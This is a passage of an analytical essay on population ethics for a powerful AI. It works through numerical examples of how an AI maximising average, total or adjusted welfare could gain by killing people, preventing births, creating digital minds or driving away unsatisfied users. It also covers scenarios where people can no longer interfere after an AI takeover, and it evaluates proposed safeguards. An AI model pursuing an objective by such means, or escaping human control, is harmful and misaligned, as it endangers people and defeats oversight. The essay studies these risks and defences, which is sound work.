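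They compare three goals such an AI might have: maximising the sum of everyone's utility, or well-being (Benthamite), the average utility (Millian), or the utility of whoever is worst off (Rawlsian). They write that a Millian AI would prefer a small population, which could mean "anything from birth control policies to outright killing".

This prediction takes up one sentence of a paper that is mainly about how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. The paper's simulations never let the AI choose the size of the population, so they don't test the prediction, and it therefore depends on the formula.

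### Total consumption or consumption per head

The Millian AI maximises

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) M(t) dt

where C is consumption at time t, u is the utility it brings, M is the chance that humanity has survived until then, and e^(−ρt) gives less weight to later times. The number of people, N, doesn't appear. If C is consumption per head, a smaller population leaves more for each person and the score rises. If C is total consumption, the score stays the same however many people share it, provided that somebody survives.

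In the equations as printed, C is total consumption. Growiec and Prettner state that individual consumption adds up to C, and they subtract C from the economy's total output. They also write that the Millian AI would care only about the total volume of consumption. Taken literally, their formula gives the AI no reason to reduce the population.

The Benthamite formula has a matching fault, because it multiplies the number of people by the utility of total consumption, as if each person consumed everything the economy provided. The Rawlsian formula, as printed, does favour a smaller population, because it uses each person's own consumption, and halving the number of people doubles everyone's equal share.

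Growiec and Prettner probably meant consumption per head, which economists normally use in such formulas. If so, their prediction follows, and their assumption of full automation strengthens it. People today produce as well as consume, so a country that lost half its workers would also lose output. Once machines do all the work in the model, another person adds almost nothing to output but still takes a share. Members of Ward's worker-run firm had a reason to expel a colleague who added less than an equal share, and under full automation everyone adds less than that.

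### Dividing 400 units

An invented example shows how far the average and the sum can diverge. Suppose an AI has 400 units of resources and divides them equally among N beings. Each receives c = 400/N and has a welfare of √c − 1, so one unit is just enough for a neutral life and each further unit helps less than the one before. Then

average = 20/√N − 1

sum = N × average = 20√N − N

The average falls whenever N rises, so it is greatest when only one being exists. The sum is greatest at N = 100, where its derivative, 10/√N − 1, is zero.

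| Beings | Units each | Average welfare | Sum of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 19 | 19 |
| 16 | 25 | 4 | 64 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| 400 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If sixteen people already exist and their average welfare is 4, an AI that maximises the average can raise it to 19 by getting rid of everyone except one person whose welfare is 19. Killing the other fifteen would raise the average among people alive at that moment, but an average of lifetime welfare across everyone who has ever lived would still include them.

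Growiec and Prettner's formula scores each moment separately. They cite Grill as its source, but Grill assigns each life to its year of birth to avoid favouring early deaths. An AI that followed Grill's version would still have a reason to prevent births but would seldom have a reason to kill.

An AI that maximised the sum would also treat the sixteen badly. It would take 21 of each person's 25 units and use them to create 84 more beings. Each of the sixteen people's welfare would fall from 4 to 1, while the sum would rise from 64 to 100.

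Economic growth would not restore what they had lost. With R units, the sum is greatest when R/4 beings exist, so each still gets four units however large R becomes. If R grew a millionfold, the AI would create a million times as many beings and leave each at a welfare of 1.

Growiec and Prettner describe the Benthamite result as the largest possible population, living lives "barely worth living". That overstates the result here, because 400 beings could have neutral lives, but their total welfare would be zero. How low the AI would push welfare depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. If welfare were c^0.1 − 1, the total would be greatest with about 139 beings, each with a welfare of only 0.11.

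They also suggest a range of goals between the two, which multiply utility by N^ν. The population's size has no weight when ν is 0 and full weight when ν is 1. With average welfare in the formula and ν at 0.75, the AI would create about 44 beings with a welfare of 2 each. With ν at 0.5 it would still leave only one being, as it would with ν at 0, because ν must exceed about 0.53 before a second is worth having.

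### Beings the AI can't affect

So far, the average has covered only the beings who share the 400 units. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) shows that an average can favour very different choices when it also covers a large "background population" that exists whatever anyone decides.

Suppose Z such beings have an average welfare of k, and the AI adds N beings with an average welfare of w. The average for everyone becomes

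k + N(w − k)/(N + Z)

If Z is much larger than N, the AI's choice hardly changes N + Z. The AI therefore does best by maximising N(w − k), the total amount by which the new beings' welfare exceeds k. This is a critical-level theory, but the unaffected beings' average welfare sets the critical level, so nobody has to judge what it should be.

If a million unaffected beings each had a welfare of 0.5, the AI would divide the 400 units among about 44 new beings, each with a welfare of 2. Creating one being with a welfare of 19 would raise the overall average from 0.5 to 0.500019, while creating the 44 would raise it to 0.500067.

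Far fewer than a million unaffected beings would change the result. Tarsney and Thomas prove that whenever one option is better than another under the critical-level theory, it also has the higher average welfare if the background population is large enough, and they give a formula for a sufficient size. Sixteen unaffected beings are enough to make creating 44 new beings better than creating one. The best number to create is 6 with 10 unaffected beings, 25 with 100 and 41 with 1,000.

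The welfare of the unaffected beings matters even more than their number. The table assumes these beings vastly outnumber any the AI could create.

| Average welfare of unaffected beings | Best number to create | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 2 |
| 0 | 100 | 1 |
| −0.1 | 123 | 0.8 |
| −0.75 | 1,600 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the AI creates 1,600 beings with bad lives because those lives are slightly less bad than the average. This is how Parfit's cases set in hell could arise in practice.

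Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations are enormous. They assume that at least 100 billion wild mammals have been alive at all times since the dinosaurs died out 66 million years ago, and that a tenth of them died each year. This gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ people alive today. Counting all vertebrates over 500 million years gives about 5 × 10²⁰.

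Most of these animals were small and died young, so Tarsney and Thomas think their average lifetime welfare was probably close to zero and may have been negative. An AI that included them all in its average would act much as if it were maximising total welfare, and would create many beings instead of few.

With a huge background population, an AI that maximises average welfare would also have the faults of one that maximises total welfare. In one example, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and the AI can either raise them all to 2 or create new people at 1.5. If nobody else counts, helping the existing people gives the higher average, however many new people the AI could create. If the average also includes a huge background population at zero, creating more than about 6.7 billion new people raises it more than helping the existing ten billion.

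A background population has this effect only if it is large compared with the number of beings the AI can create. Suppose the AI had 400 million units instead of 400, and the million unaffected beings still had a welfare of 0.5. Under the critical-level theory, the best outcome would be 44 million new beings at a welfare of 2, but the average would be highest with about 860,000 at a welfare of 20.6. An AI maximising the average would never create more than a million, however much its resources grew.

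Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate that a civilisation spread through space could support 10⁵² digital lives, which would make the number of past animals on Earth negligible by comparison. They reply that the universe is at least a hundred times larger than the part we could ever reach, so most life may be beyond anyone's influence. But they accept that life elsewhere is speculative. If there is none, the lives under a very powerful AI's influence would soon outnumber the background population, and maximising average welfare would no longer be much like maximising the total.

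### Counting only the future

Designers could tell the AI to ignore the past and everywhere it can't reach. This would remove the ancient mammals from the average, but Tarsney and Thomas show that it can bring two agents with the same goal into conflict. The agents could be an AI and its successor, or the same AI at different times.

The earlier agent can create either one being with welfare 0, who will be gone before the later agent chooses, or one with welfare −1, who will still have a whole life ahead at that point. The later agent can then create either three beings with welfare 5 or one with welfare 6.

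| Earlier choice | Later choice | Average the earlier agent sees | Average the later agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the earlier agent creates the being at 0, the later agent will create one being at 6, and the average will be 3. If the earlier agent creates the being at −1, the later agent will create three at 5 to dilute the bad life, and the average will be 3.5. The earlier agent therefore creates a bad life to influence its successor, though both agents would prefer the outcome in the first row.

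Tarsney and Thomas add that even an average restricted to the future includes a large background population. Most human choices will hardly affect how many wild animals live during the next century or how well they fare, and those animals will include at least 10¹² mammals. This holds for most human decisions, but an AI in control of the planet could change the number of wild animals too.

### Digital minds

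The beings an AI creates need not be human. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses minds that run on computers and assumes that suitably designed ones could be conscious. People could copy such minds as quickly as they could build the hardware, and supporting each one might cost much less than supporting a human. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a person. Its pleasure might be more intense and last longer, because evolution would not have limited it.

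Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a *super-beneficiary*. Suppose a digital mind gets as much from one unit as a human gets from ten, so that its welfare is √(10c) − 1. An AI that maximised the average would give all 400 units to one digital mind, whose welfare would be about 62. An AI that maximised the sum would create 1,000 digital minds with a welfare of 1 each. Neither AI would keep any humans, so people would gain little from replacing one goal with the other.

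An AI could also raise the average without removing anyone, by creating digital minds. If eight billion people have a welfare of 5, adding 792 billion digital minds at 100 raises the average to about 99. An average-maximising AI may therefore favour an enormous population. But once those minds exist, doubling every human's welfare would raise the average by only 0.05, and each new child with a welfare of 5 would lower it.

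If welfare consists of getting what one wants, the AI could create minds that want very little. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Suppose 90 people each have 60% of their preferences satisfied, and the AI adds 910 minds with only this preference. The average rises to 96.4%, but none of the original 90 people is better off.

Some theories of welfare don't count preferences this odd. Shulman and Bostrom reply that digital minds could instead want love, knowledge and friendship, and that designers could make versions of these easy to obtain in virtual reality.

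Copying also makes it unclear how many beings there are. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or just another instance of the original. Suppose 100 people each have a welfare of 5, and one digital mind runs in 900 identical copies at 100. The average is 90.5 if each copy counts, but about 5.9 if the copies count as one being. A hospital's managers don't face this problem, since they can agree on how many patients are in the building even if they may argue about whom to include.

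Shulman and Bostrom expect there to be economic pressure to delete older digital minds often and replace them with more productive ones. A momentary average would reward deleting any mind as soon as a happier replacement was available. If every mind has a welfare of 10 a year, the momentary average is also the same for one mind that lives for 1,000 years as for 1,000 minds that live for a year each, one after another. The lifetime average strongly favours long lives, since it is 10,000 in the first case and 10 in the second.

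### The case against a single utility function

Maximising average welfare, total welfare or a compromise between them can lead a powerful AI to results that almost nobody wants. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that a better formula would not solve the problem. He thinks an AI that makes high-stakes decisions about human lives should have no utility function in the strict sense, meaning a rule that ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number.

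His argument starts from theorems like those Greaves describes. Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations has at least one of six troubling implications. These include the repugnant conclusion, a form of the sadistic conclusion, and the claim that one population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier. An AI with a utility function over populations would have to act on at least one of the six.

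The proofs construct a cycle. Under one appealing principle, population B is at least as good as A, under another, C is at least as good as B, and so on, until the last principle ranks A above the population at the end of the chain. No assignment of scores to the populations can satisfy all these comparisons. Eckersley proposes that the AI treat some of them as uncertain. He proves that at least two must be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would determine it.

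He argues that learning values from people wouldn't remove the conflict, because their answers about pairs of outcomes would contain it too. Giving the average and the sum fixed weights wouldn't remove it either, since one can easily outweigh the other. Suppose the AI with 400 units gave a weight of 70% to the average and 30% to the sum. It would create about 95 beings, close to the 100 that would maximise the sum, because sums of welfare are usually much larger numbers than averages.

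Eckersley considers giving an AI probabilities instead, such as 70% confidence that one outcome is better than another. This avoids the problem of scale, because a probability of this kind doesn't record how much better the outcome would be. But the AI then needs another rule for deciding what to do.

When a comparison remains uncertain, Eckersley suggests that the AI might ask people, choose at random, look for a clearly better option or do nothing, though he admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing isn't neutral when the question is who should exist, because people will go on being born and dying.

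The theorems show that every complete ranking conflicts with some strong intuition, but not that all these conflicts are equally dangerous. Someone could reasonably accept the repugnant conclusion before accepting that the best world contains one person. But people disagree about which implication to accept, and Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to choose one on their behalf, which seems right for an AI whose decisions nobody could reverse.

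### Whether an AI would have this goal

No deployed system is known to have the goal of maximising average welfare, and none controls who exists. Growiec and Prettner's prediction applies only to an AI that has taken over, can redistribute consumption and control the population, and aims to serve human welfare but measures it as an average. The prediction describes what would follow if all these assumptions held, and is not evidence that they will.

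An AI might acquire an averaged objective even if nobody chose averagism. Growiec and Prettner mention output per head and reported life satisfaction as imperfect measures of human flourishing that societies already pursue. Both are averages over whoever is alive, and a government could easily ask an AI planner to raise them. China's leaders hoped to raise income per head partly by limiting births, so such measures can affect population policy even without AI.

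Eckersley points out that these conflicts also arise, on a small scale, in ordinary decision-support systems. A program that helps allocate doctors' time, tests and money affects how long patients live and whether they can have children, even if its designers never think of it as shaping a population.

A further objection is that trained systems may not maximise anything. The calculations above show only that an incentive exists. A system that learns from rewards may acquire habits that worked in training without learning to pursue a high score by every possible means. If its actions in training could not affect births or deaths, it had no chance to discover that changing them raises an average.

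Growiec and Prettner expect training to produce forward-looking agents that seek reward by any means, but they rely on earlier arguments for this and offer no new evidence. The objection is weaker against a planning program that searches for the action that scores highest. Such a program can select an action that reduces a population without any experience of doing so, provided that its model of the world implies that fewer people means more for each and that it is allowed to consider such actions.

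Rights could rule out the worst of those actions. An AI that may not kill or coerce anyone could still discourage people from having children, or create happier beings to raise the average. Requiring human approval would protect existing people better than possible ones, who have no vote. The plywood cooperatives didn't expel members when prices rose, but they admitted hardly any new ones. But many people want children and care about future generations, so they would probably oppose a policy of keeping future people from existing. Neither safeguard would help if, as Growiec and Prettner assume, people could no longer interfere with the AI after it had taken over.

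### Rewards averaged over raters and users

Present-day chatbots are only loosely comparable. Companies train many of them to earn high average ratings, but if a company hires the raters and chooses the questions, the chatbot can't affect who is in the average. Although training may then favour the majority's tastes, it gives the chatbot no incentive to change the raters.

A system that learns from its own users, like Cursor's coding model or the chatbot trained on "Love" reactions, is closer to the average-maximising AI, because its responses can affect who stays to give feedback. If hard-to-please users left either service, its average score could rise even though the service had not improved for anyone.

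So the incentive may be present, but neither set of published results shows whether the mix of users changed. Whether training would reveal the incentive depends on how training assigns credit, as Krueger and colleagues found with simulated recommenders.

The chatbot also differs in two large ways from an AI that maximises average welfare. A "Love" reaction is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going, and a user who leaves a chatbot still exists and can try another one. The second difference would matter less if software agents counted as users and a system could launch them, because it could then raise its average by creating users designed to be satisfied.

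## Whether the same defences work when the optimiser decides who exists

A hospital's average is harder to game if it still counts patients who leave, if the list of patients closes before treatment starts, and if the score allows for how ill each patient was. Designers could give similar rules to an AI that controlled births and deaths. The test of each rule is whether the AI would still gain by killing someone, preventing a birth or creating new beings. Contributors to an online forum have proposed keeping the dead in the average. The other rules extend the hospital methods by analogy, though some resemble views that philosophers have discussed.

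### Keeping the dead in the average

In the earlier example with A at 8 and B at 3, killing B raised the average among the living from 5.5 to 8. In *nonpersonal preferences of neverexisted people*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, one contributor suggests keeping B in the average with a welfare of zero, so that B's death lowers the average to 4. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, Phil Goetz's *Average utilitarianism must be correct?*, a commenter says the average should cover all people, "but dead people are hard to help". Replies identify the commenter as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder.

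If n people have ever lived, killing one whose welfare is v changes this average by −v/n, provided nobody else's welfare changes. The AI would then lower its own objective by killing anyone whose life is going well. The rule also protects the sixteen people who shared 400 units of resources in the earlier example. Killing fifteen raised the average among the living from 4 to 19, but with the dead counted at zero it would lower the average to about 1.2.

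The rule even blocks some killings that a summed objective would favour. Replacing B with a new person at 4 raises the sum from 11 to 12 but lowers this average from 5.5 to 4, because B still counts as one of the three people averaged over. The LessWrong contributor points out that most total utilitarians don't regard killing people and replacing them with happier ones as an improvement. If they need an extra rule about death, averagists can reasonably have one too.

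But the rule rewards killing people whose welfare is below zero. If B's welfare is −3, the average is 2.5, and killing B raises it to 4. Many people would accept B's early death if B wanted it and nobody could relieve B's suffering, but the rule ignores what B wants. An AI that maximised only the present average would also kill B during a bad year, even if many good years would follow.

The AI may also kill people with good lives if this helps others enough. If 144 people share the 400 units, each has a welfare of 0.67. Killing 44 of them would leave the other 100 with a welfare of 1 each, and the average for all 144 would rise to 0.69.

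Giving the dead a lower score would make such killings rarer without ruling them out. Rusonik and Gilboa discuss a similar trade-off in a 2025 paper also called *Population Ethics*. They assign a number to each position a person can occupy, and these positions can include being dead. One of their axioms implies that a death is acceptable if enough other people each become slightly richer, for example by having a monthly income of $1,100 instead of $1,000. They suggest that the axiom may be less objectionable when extreme outcomes are excluded.

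Counting the dead doesn't remove the incentive to prevent B's birth, which would still lower the average. The contributor who proposed the rule intended it to give averagists no reason to create people like B, but a reason not to eliminate them once they exist. Goetz objected to Yudkowsky's comment on similar grounds, asking whether it would be better to prevent people from having children who would be born into below-average circumstances.

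The rule can also count against people who are as happy as everyone else. Another participant in the first discussion compares a world of ten happy immortals with one that also contains ten happy people who eventually die. If everyone has a welfare of 8 while alive, the average in the second world is 8 until the mortals die and 4 from then on. The contributor who proposed the rule didn't accept that the second world was worse, but said they would if each group had ten trillion people. An AI following the rule would have a reason to prevent the birth of anyone it couldn't keep alive indefinitely.

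The welfare of the living also counts for less as the number of dead grows. The same participant imagines that someone can save Oog, an early human, from one blow with a club, or Thag from three blows a century later. Suppose each blow costs one unit of welfare, and that ten people have ever lived by Oog's time and 100 by Thag's. Saving Oog then raises the average in his time by 0.1, while saving Thag raises the average in his by only 0.03.

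Another suggestion in the discussion is to score each dead person by the total welfare of their life. Unlike a score of zero, this distinguishes someone who died under torture from someone who died happy. The result is a lifetime average, which still favours preventing B's birth.

### Counting only the people on a list

The counterpart of a fixed cohort is a list of everyone alive on a set date. Everyone on the list stays in the denominator, so if the dead again score zero, killing someone whose life is good lowers the average. Nobody born later joins the list, so the AI gains nothing by preventing B's birth or by creating happy beings. With 400 units and sixteen people on the list, it would give each person 25 units and create nobody.

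The list removes the AI's incentive to stop new people from existing, but it doesn't protect them once they exist. Suppose the AI can create 84 digital workers whose labour would increase the 400 units to 484, but who would live miserable lives, with a welfare of −10 each. The welfare of each of the sixteen people on the list would rise from 4 to 4.5, so the AI would create the workers. Killing a child born the day after the list closed would not lower its score either.

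Such a list fits the common view that we have no reason to create happy people, but leaving out everyone born later is very hard to defend. Presentism, the view that only people who exist now count, seems to have few, if any, serious defenders. Greaves compares a future in which everyone has a blissful life with one in which the same number of people have hellish lives. If none of these people exists yet, presentism implies that the two futures are equally good.

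Necessitarianism instead counts only the people who will exist whatever we decide. Greaves lists David Heyd among its advocates and says Peter Singer has discussed it sympathetically. Under this view, a hospital choosing between treatments that don't affect births would count next year's babies. But the view's ranking of two plans can change when a third becomes available, as in this example, which adds numbers to one of Greaves's.

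| | Welfare of an existing woman | Welfare of a possible child |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 5 | 100 |
| Plan 3 | 4 | Never exists |

If only Plans 1 and 2 are available, the child will exist either way, so the child counts and Plan 2 is better. If Plan 3 is also available, the child's existence depends on the decision, so the child no longer counts and Plan 1 is best because it is slightly better for the woman. An AI that could prevent any birth would always have something like Plan 3 available, so necessitarianism would give no weight to anyone not yet conceived.

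Some people who are neutral about adding happy lives still think adding a life of unrelieved suffering makes the world worse. Designers could therefore count later beings only when their welfare is below zero. This would stop the AI from creating the 84 miserable workers, but would also give it a reason to prevent ordinary births. If a child has a 99% chance of a welfare of 50 and a 1% chance of −10, only the bad possibility counts, so the birth has an expected value of −0.1.

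Designers could also renew the list every year, as a clinic can start a new cohort. Children would then count from the January after they were born. But an AI that cared about future lists could improve next year's average by preventing births this year, or by killing unhappy children before the new list began. An AI that cared only about the current list wouldn't do this to raise a later average, but it would still give children no weight until they joined a list.

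### Scoring each being against what was expected

Risk adjustment would score each being by the difference between its actual welfare and the welfare a model predicted from its starting circumstances. Suppose the model predicts 9 for A and 2 for B, but A's actual welfare is 8 and B's is 3. A scores −1 and B scores +1, so the average is zero. Killing B would lower the average to −1, even though B is much worse off than A. The rule therefore protects people who start with poor prospects and do a little better than predicted.

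The AI would instead gain by killing A, which would raise the average to +1. Surgeons had a similar reason to refuse patients who were sicker than their records suggested. Keeping the dead in the average at a welfare of zero would remove the AI's incentive, because A would then score −9 and the average would fall to −4. As in hospitals, the adjustment works better when everyone is still counted.

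The AI would have a reason to prevent the births of people it expected to fall short of the model's prediction. B's birth lowers an ordinary average but wouldn't necessarily lower this one. The birth of someone predicted to reach 50 who would reach only 45 would lower it, even though that person would have a far better life than A or B.

This rule does worst when the AI can create new beings. A being with a predicted welfare of −20 and an actual welfare of −15 scores +5, so adding it to A and B raises the average from zero to about 1.7. The AI could create any number of beings who suffer slightly less than the model predicts. A hospital that exaggerates its patients' illnesses changes only their records, but an AI could create minds with a real and painful defect, repair part of it, and take credit for the improvement.

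It would also be hard to make a fair prediction. New York can estimate a patient's risk from the results of many hospitals, most of which the patient's own surgeon doesn't influence. If one AI controlled everyone's circumstances, there would be no comparable beings outside its influence, and predictions based on the past would be of little use for new kinds of digital mind.

The closest relative of this rule in Greaves's survey compares each person with the best life open to them, so that low expectations can't produce a good score. It defines the harm to person x in outcome i as

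harm = (highest welfare x could have had in any available outcome) − (x's welfare in outcome i)

and ranks outcomes by the total harm to everyone who exists in them, with the lowest total best. If B could have a lifetime welfare of 240 and somebody kills B halfway through, leaving a total of 120, the harm is 120. If B never exists, there is no harm to B. If B lives out the full life, there is no harm either, so the AI gains nothing by preventing the birth.

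That neutrality disappears if B's life could have been better. Suppose the AI can create a person at 90 or at 100, or create nobody. Creating the person at 90 counts as a harm of 10, so the theory ranks it below creating nobody, even though a life at 90 may be excellent. Greaves, following Jacob Ross, calls this the "problem of improvable life avoidance". An AI that was never sure it had found the best design for a mind would have a reason not to create any.

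She considers another problem more serious. If the AI chooses between creating one group of people at welfare level 2 and an entirely different group at 50, and neither group could have had better lives, the harm is zero in both cases, so the theory ranks the two as equally good. This matters especially for digital minds, because a designer who changes a mind enough may be creating a different being rather than improving the same one. Greaves reports that Christopher Meacham avoids the problem by matching people in one outcome with counterparts in the other, so that a person at 2 has a counterpart at 50 and counts as harmed.

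### Rules outside the objective

Designers could keep the objective and restrict what the AI may do to raise it. They could forbid the AI to kill, require it to get permission before creating a new mind, and leave decisions about births to people. Greaves notes that moral theories often include constraints of this kind, which limit how far we may go in pursuing a better outcome.

If people fixed only the size of the population, the AI could still choose who was in it, just as a full service can still choose whom it serves. In a population of two, the AI could replace B with someone who scores 9, which would raise both the average and the sum. People would therefore have to control who joins and leaves, as well as how many exist.

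Unlike a low score for the dead, a ban on killing can't be outweighed by any number of small gains to other people. But it is hard to decide what the ban should cover. If it covers any action that might cause a death, the AI can't build a road or approve a medicine. If it covers only deliberate killing, the AI could still withhold treatment from unhappy people, much as surgeons who feared for their ratings refused patients without meaning to harm them.

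The AI could influence births without making any decision about them. If it planned a country's housing, it could discourage couples from having children by building few homes large enough for families. The path-specific objective that Farquhar and colleagues tested on a simulated news site suggests a remedy. The AI would calculate average welfare as if births had followed some default course, so changing them would not improve its score. But someone would have to estimate how many children people would have had without the AI, which would be very difficult if it had been running the economy for decades. Even with this objective, its housing policy could reduce births by accident.

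Restrictions of this kind don't settle what the right population would be. Greaves reports that Arrhenius proved versions of the impossibility theorems about which outcome we ought to choose, as well as about which is better. A complete set of rules for choosing between populations would therefore face much the same conflicts as a formula for ranking them. An AI that left these choices to people wouldn't need a complete set of rules. People would still have to decide, though they could change their minds.

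The table below applies each rule to people whose lives would be good but below average. It assumes that the AI's choice affects nobody else's welfare and that anyone who dies loses good years.

| Rule | Does the AI gain by killing them? | Does it gain by preventing their birth? | Which new beings would it create? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the living | Yes | Yes | Any whose welfare is above the average |
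| Dead counted at zero | No | Yes | Those above the average, preferably immortal |
| List of people alive on a set date | No, if they are on the list | No | It has no preference, even about miserable lives |
| Welfare compared with a prediction, dead removed | Yes, if they score below the average | Yes, if they would score below the average | Any likely to beat a low prediction |
| Harm compared with the best available life | No | Only if their lives could have been better | None for their own sake |
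| Rules outside the objective | The rules forbid it, but may not cover neglect | People decide, but the AI may influence them | Only those that people permit |
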